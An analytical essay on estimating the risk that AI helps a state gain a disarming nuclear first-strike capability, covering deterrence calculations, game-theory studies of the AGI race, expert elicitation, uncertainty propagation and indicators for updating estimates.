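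A defender's quickest responses make accidents more likely, and that risk also affects the attacker's decision. Suppose adopting launch on warning raises the chance of a mistaken launch from 0.1 to 1 percent a year. The ten-year risk then rises from about 1 to nearly 10 percent. The attacker would suffer that launch, so waiting becomes more dangerous for it too. If failure is 99 times as bad as success is good, the chance of success the attacker needs before striking falls from about 98 to just under 90 percent.

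Launch on warning would also make a first strike less likely to succeed, so it might still deter the attacker. But both countries would bear the risk of an accidental launch even if the suspected capability never worked. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* says governments are unlikely to let machines decide on a nuclear launch. It predicts that AI will make people more likely to choose war because of arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines.

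The defender might instead attack its rival's AI programme. Mueller lists possible targets, including data centres, chip factories, power supplies and researchers, and methods ranging from missiles to quiet sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will let its owner dominate others is enough to create a motive for preventive war. The motive is stronger if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

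*Superintelligence Strategy* would turn this threat into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would also be unreliable, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. The lack of a clear trigger is a serious problem for stability because a frightened government might act on weak evidence while its rival believed it had done nothing to provoke an attack.

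In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge preventive war to be unlikely. They think a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. If the same is true of nuclear forces, the greatest danger may come from a state that is about to lose its advantage.

### RAND's 2026 papers on the race to AGI

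*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study these incentives. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other, so both do. Adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the contest less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers both countries share, such as misuse of AI or AI systems with the wrong goals.

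A disarming capability could serve as the wonder weapon in Root's model, but it mainly threatens one country, whereas uncontrolled AI could harm both. The shared danger that might encourage nuclear restraint is instead an accident or a failed strike.

This kind of analysis can easily omit differences in perception, as an earlier RAND model does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that countries are more likely to speed up when the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk. For simplicity, they assume that both countries have the same information and the same view of the benefits and risks, which rules out the misjudgements that Mueller and Brundage worry about.

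*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. If these measures made falling behind less dangerous, leaders would have less reason to attack early.

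The approach draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War. In 1960, Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that nuclear forces able to survive an attack would be the best insurance against war by accident or false alarm. A government with such forces can wait to find out whether an alarm is real before responding.

### What a model should report

A model of stability should include each side's beliefs alongside the analyst's estimate of success. In this invented example, failure is 99 times as bad for the attacker as success is good.

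| | Quiet year | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's estimate that the strike would work | 60% | 60% |
| Attacker's estimate | 85% | 85% |
| Defender's estimate | 95% | 95% |
| Risk of attack, as the attacker sees it | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of success the attacker needs | 98% | 79% |
| Attacker's better option | Wait | Strike |

The analyst is right that the strike would often fail, but in the crisis the overconfident attacker prefers it to waiting. The defender is even more pessimistic about its own forces, so it has reason to raise its alert level in the quiet year, which could help bring about the crisis. Reassurance could prevent the attack without changing the weapons. If the defender convinced the attacker that its risk of being attacked was only 5 percent, the attacker would need a 94 percent chance of success to prefer striking, so it would wait.

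The model should also report how much damage each side would suffer if it struck first and if its rival struck first, because the critical risks depend on these figures. Ellsberg's scheme uses four quantities for each country: the values it places on no war, on striking first and on being struck first, and the chance it sees of an enemy attack. He described the scheme as at most "a machine for asking useful questions". He complained that policymakers tended to reject such schemes as too simple and then rely on cruder assumptions.

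Nobody can measure a leader's values directly, so the analyst should try different assumptions about them and see whether the answer changes. In the crisis example, the attacker would still prefer to strike even if it considered failure 999 times as bad as success was good. But it would wait if the perceived risk of attack fell from 20 to 10 percent.

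## How should the uncertainty be estimated and reported?

Most inputs to a model of a disarming strike are rough estimates, and multiplying them compounds their errors. A single final figure doesn't show how large the combined error could be or which input causes most of it.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on reactor safety studies divides uncertainty in a way that also suits models of a disarming strike. It separates chance from lack of knowledge, then divides lack of knowledge into unknown parameter values, doubt about the model's structure, and risks left out of the model.

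| Source of uncertainty | Example | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Whether a normally reliable missile fails on the day | Calculate the spread of outcomes with an exchange model |
| Unknown values | How far away a sonar can detect a particular submarine | Give each value a range and run a simulation |
| The model's structure | Whether an advance in AI would help with every capability or only some | Run rival versions and compare the results |
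| Missing routes | A sensor nobody has thought of | Add a separate allowance and watch for surprises |

Research can reduce uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge but not uncertainty that comes from chance, so the analyst should separate the two. Suppose an attacker's chance of destroying each of four submarines is either 80 or 98 percent, and both are equally likely. Its chance of destroying all four is then either 41 or 92 percent. The average is 67 percent, close to the 66 percent it would have if it knew that its chance against each submarine was 90 percent. With better data on its sensors, the attacker could learn whether its chance of destroying all four was 41 or 92 percent, but not which submarine would escape by luck.

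Many of the values an analyst lacks are classified, so somebody knows them. A navy can measure the noise of its own submarines, for example, while a rival has to estimate it. Governments may therefore be less uncertain than a wide range in a public study suggests, and analysts should state which ranges secret data could narrow.

When a model leaves out a known risk, NRC guidance allows analysts to use a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the omission does not matter. Suppose a requirement tree puts the threat at 0.8 percent but omits sabotage of the missiles before launch. If the highest expert estimate for sabotage would add only 0.05 percentage points, the analyst can safely leave it out.

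That calculation is impossible for a route nobody has listed. For such gaps, the NRC suggests monitoring, feedback and corrective action. Generous and colleagues propose a more active approach, in which American laboratories would use AI on a large scale to search for new threats. They argue that AI can explore routes people have not considered, so a state cannot know what a rival's AI might find without running such a search itself.

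### Asking experts

No single specialist can fill in the whole tree, so a panel needs people who understand sonar, missiles, command systems and AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends a similar mixture for biological weapons, including people who work on defences. For submarines, that would mean including officers with long experience of avoiding detection. Jackson and colleagues report that experts who know both AI and the field it might affect are especially scarce, so the organisers may have to brief the AI experts on the military subjects and the other experts on AI.

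Conditional questions let specialists stay close to what they know. A sonar engineer who is asked whether a state could follow every rival submarine by 2040 has to guess how fast AI will improve. A better question is how likely this would be if, by 2035, AI could design sonar experiments as well as a good research team. AI researchers can then estimate how likely that condition is. Later questions should assume that the earlier steps succeeded, so that the answers reflect the dependence between capabilities.

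*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation SaferAI, uses the IDEA protocol to collect experts' answers. Other researchers had already used this protocol in fields such as environmental risk. Each expert first works alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their estimates. The discussion can expose a misunderstood question, or evidence that only one person knew about. It may also help correct experts' tendency to give too much weight to recent, prominent events, a bias described in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). For example, a missile specialist asked today might think mainly of the 2026 campaign against Iran's launchers.

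The organisers can test the experts on questions with known answers, which declassified records could supply, such as how often an old interceptor hit its target or how late a satellite programme finished. An expert who gives 20 ranges with 90 percent confidence should capture the true answer about 18 times, and one who captures it only ten times is badly overconfident. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts whose ranges are both reliable and narrow, since anyone can capture the answer with a wide enough range. Murray and colleagues give their experts calibration exercises but weight all the experts equally. Skill at judging old programmes may not carry over to sensors that do not exist yet, so an analyst who weights experts by their test results should also report the result with equal weights.

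How the analyst combines experts' estimates can matter as much as which experts give them. If five experts put a probability at 1, 2, 5, 20 and 50 percent, the mean is about 16 percent, but the median is 5 percent. A report should give both figures and explain why the two highest estimates are so far from the rest.

Averaging each input separately across experts can also produce a result that no expert believes. Suppose one expert gives submarine tracking an 80 percent chance of arriving, and launcher tracking a 10 percent chance if submarine tracking arrives. Another gives 10 and 80 percent. Each expert's estimates imply an 8 percent chance of getting both capabilities, but multiplying the averages gives about 20 percent. Murray and colleagues avoid this by taking all the inputs for each simulation run from the same expert.

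### How errors multiply

Suppose an analyst multiplies five conditional probabilities of 30 percent each and gets 0.24 percent. If all five estimates are too high by a factor of 2, or all five are too low by a factor of 2, the product is wrong by a factor of 32 (2⁵). The true figure could be as low as 0.008 percent or as high as 7.8 percent.

If the errors are independent, some of them will cancel out. The typical combined error then grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

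2^√5 ≈ 4.7

A typical range would be 0.05 to 1.1 percent. But the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because someone who overestimates AI's effect on satellite design will probably overestimate its effect on sonar too. If the correlation between the errors were 0.5, the typical combined error would be a factor of about 15.

A Monte Carlo simulation does the same for a whole requirement tree. The computer draws a value for every input from its range, works through the AND and OR gates, and records the result. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of results shows how uncertain the total is. If an input appears in several branches, the computer must use the same draw in all of them.

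The next table gives an invented estimate of the chance that an attacker will have all five capabilities by 2040. Each row assumes that the attacker has the capabilities in the rows above it, and the low and high values are equally likely. The last column shows how the overall chance changes when that row's value goes from low to high and the others stay at their averages.

| Capability | Low | Average | High | Chance of all five |
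|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking submarines | 2% | 10% | 18% | 0.16–1.46% |
| Tracking mobile launchers | 40% | 60% | 80% | 0.54–1.08% |
| Beating launch on warning | 30% | 50% | 70% | 0.49–1.13% |
| Destroying silos | 85% | 90% | 95% | 0.77–0.86% |
| Intercepting a few dozen warheads | 10% | 30% | 50% | 0.27–1.35% |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.81 percent. With two values for each input, there are 32 combinations, few enough to calculate without a simulation. The results range from 0.02 to 4.8 percent, and about four-fifths lie between 0.05 and 2.1 percent. Half are below 0.3 percent, but a few high results raise the average to 0.81 percent.

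This calculation treats the errors in the five inputs as independent. The NRC warns that when several inputs rest on the same data, a simulation has to vary them together. If all five were either at their low values or at their high values, the total would be 0.02 percent or 4.8 percent. The average would be 2.4 percent, three times the average with independent errors, even though each input's range is unchanged.

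### Which input is worth studying?

The last column of the table is a simple sensitivity analysis. Submarine tracking contributes the most uncertainty, because varying it across its range changes the total by a factor of nine. Doing the same for silos changes the total by only about a tenth. Submarine tracking is also the bottleneck, because it is the least likely of the five capabilities. The bottleneck is not always the largest source of uncertainty. If physicists had firmly established that the chance of tracking submarines was 10 percent, tracking would still be the bottleneck, but studying it further would not narrow the estimate.

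The value of resolving uncertainty about an input depends on whether the answer could change a decision. Suppose a $10 billion programme could remove the threat, and the defender counts a successful disarming capability as a $1 trillion loss. The programme is worth buying if the chance of that capability is above 1 percent. At 0.81 percent, the defender would not buy it and would accept an expected loss of $8.1 billion.

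If a study could establish whether the chance of submarine tracking is 2 or 18 percent, the overall chance would become either 0.16 or 1.46 percent. At the higher figure, the defender would buy the programme and save $4.6 billion on average. The two answers are equally likely, so the study would be worth up to $2.3 billion. A study of silos would be worth nothing for this decision, because even the highest silo value would leave the overall chance below 1 percent, too low to justify buying the programme.

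### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. To estimate the effect of AI, experts considered AI systems of increasing skill, measured by the hardest task each could solve in a standard hacking test.

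The workload was heavy. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who accepted gave estimates for only one model, of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. For the other eight models, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage. No single factor explained the increase across the models. Expected damage fell in the other two, but this may be an artefact, because the simulated experts sometimes gave narrower ranges than the ones they started from. The narrower ranges excluded the rare, very damaging attacks, which lowered the average.

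The researchers compared the human and simulated experts on the ransomware model. The two groups' probabilities differed by only about 6 percent on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Some of the two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk differed by more than a factor of ten. The human experts were not entirely consistent either. One gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting value.

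Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person in a field with plenty of data.

The cyber models leave out improvements in defences and entirely new types of attack, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Jackson and colleagues report similar problems from a workshop of 22 experts. Most current models of AI risk assume independent inputs, which is rarely justified. Estimating the correlations is laborious because the number of pairs grows from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten.

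### What would have to change for nuclear forces

Cybersecurity experts can start from records of real attacks, but the US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) finds a fundamental lack of direct evidence about nuclear war and notes that expert judgement is often all there is. Biological weapons are a closer parallel than cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that biological weapons experts must reason about attacks that have never happened, which makes calibration training and an organised way of recording disagreement especially important.

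SaferAI's formula would also need new terms. Average damage per year makes sense for ransomware because there are so many attacks. A disarming strike might happen once or never, so the model should estimate when the attacker will have the capabilities and how well a strike would then work. It would also have to replace hacking tests with physical measures, such as a sonar's range, the time between satellite passes or the number of interceptors a factory can make in a month.

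The model has to include the defender's response from the start. Omitting it may be tolerable in a one-year forecast of ransomware, but a disarming capability could take a decade to build, which gives the defender time to respond. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many AI risk models give only a lower bound, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. This does not hold for a disarming strike, because omitting a countermeasure makes the estimate too high, even though omitting a possible route to the strike makes it too low.

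Simulated experts would be less useful too, because a model trained on public text has no access to classified values. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI to judge the risks of AI is circular, because the estimator may share the weaknesses of the systems it assesses.

Analysts can check some parts of the estimate, but not the final probability, because there is no record of disarming strikes to compare it with. They could ask experts to forecast the results of the next interceptor tests or the number of radar satellites in orbit in two years, and see who was right. They could also apply the model to past forces, as Wu did with China's, and compare its inputs with records that governments later declassify. Good results would make the parts more credible without proving that they would work together.

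### Do numbers give false precision?

A figure such as 0.81 percent looks like a measurement, and readers may remember it after they have forgotten the assumptions behind it. Adding detail to the model can make this worse. Participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues were sceptical of complex models built on poor data, because the results can be very sensitive to guesses. One important input is how much AI will change the timescales of military science, and Pruet and colleagues write that nobody can yet quantify this.

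Murray and colleagues reply that words such as "significantly" are much harder to prove wrong than numbers. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise occurs, its makers know they have to review it. Verbal judgements also rest on the same assumptions as numerical ones, but readers cannot inspect them. Suppose a report calls each of five steps "plausible" and concludes that the threat is plausible. If the word means 30 percent for each step, the chance of all five is 0.24 percent, but if it means 70 percent, the chance is 17 percent. Even without numbers, a government has to decide whether to change its submarines, and leaving them unchanged means acting as if the danger is small.

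The reply is stronger for the parts of the model than for the total, because a forecast of satellite numbers can be checked within a few years, while the total may never be. Analysts should therefore use numbers throughout but round the total heavily. In the invented example, "around 1 in 100" reflects the evidence better than 0.81 percent does.

Comparisons between options may be more reliable than estimates of the total threat. The National Academies suggest that relative risks can be more useful to decision-makers than absolute ones. If one model estimates the threat at 0.3 percent and another at 3 percent, but covered roads reduce it more than extra silos in both, the government can choose between those two options without deciding which model is right. Averaging the two models would be harder to justify. Weather forecasters weight their models by past accuracy, but no model of a disarming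 strike has such a record.

### What to report, and what to watch for

For the invented example, a short report might read:

> The chance that the attacker will have all five capabilities by 2040 is around 1 in 100. It could plausibly be as low as 1 in 2,000 or as high as 1 in 50. This assumes that the defender adds no major countermeasures and that the errors in our estimates are independent. If the errors were all in the same direction, the average would be about three times as high. Tracking submarines is the main obstacle and the largest source of uncertainty. We have not included methods that nobody has yet identified.

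A government could publish the tree and keep the most sensitive values secret, so that outside experts could look for missing branches without seeing classified data. Participants in the workshop suggested something similar for AI risk models, since the structure is often more useful to others than the exact inputs.

The report should also list signs that would change the estimate, so that readers can tell when it is out of date.

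| Part of the estimate | Would raise it | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Drones that follow quiet submarines for months in the open ocean | Quieter submarines entering service |
| Mobile launchers | Radar satellites that pass over every few minutes | Widespread decoys and covered roads |
| Missile defence | Successful tests against realistic decoys, and mass production | Repeated failures in flight tests |
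| AI research | Faster progress in experiments that need physical equipment | Gains that remain limited to software |

Pruet and colleagues propose two measures that could help with the last row: how much AI output of a given quality a country can produce, and how quickly it could redirect its computers to a national purpose. A sharp improvement in either could show that the country can begin a large research effort at short notice.

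Signs can mislead, so the analyst should decide in advance how much each one will count. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes using Bayes' rule for this, with allowance for false alarms and missed warnings. Suppose the chance that the attacker will be able to track submarines is 10 percent. Unusual sea trials would occur 60 percent of the time if it was on course to succeed, and 10 percent of the time if it was not. Seeing the trials would then raise the chance to 40 percent:

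(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4

The chance of all five capabilities would rise from 0.8 to 3.2 percent. If the trials did not appear, the chance of submarine tracking would fall to about 5 percent.

Secrecy makes the absence of a sign less reassuring. If outsiders would see the attacker's trials only 20 percent of the time, seeing none would lower the chance only from 10 to 9 percent. Generous and colleagues make the same point about AI breakthroughs, which other countries would try to conceal if the breakthroughs gave a military advantage.

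Workshop participants generally agreed that analysts should update their estimates when new evidence appears, not only on a fixed schedule. This requires analysts to record the evidence behind each input. If a new AI model makes sonar experiments much faster, analysts can then find every estimate that assumed the experiments would stay slow.
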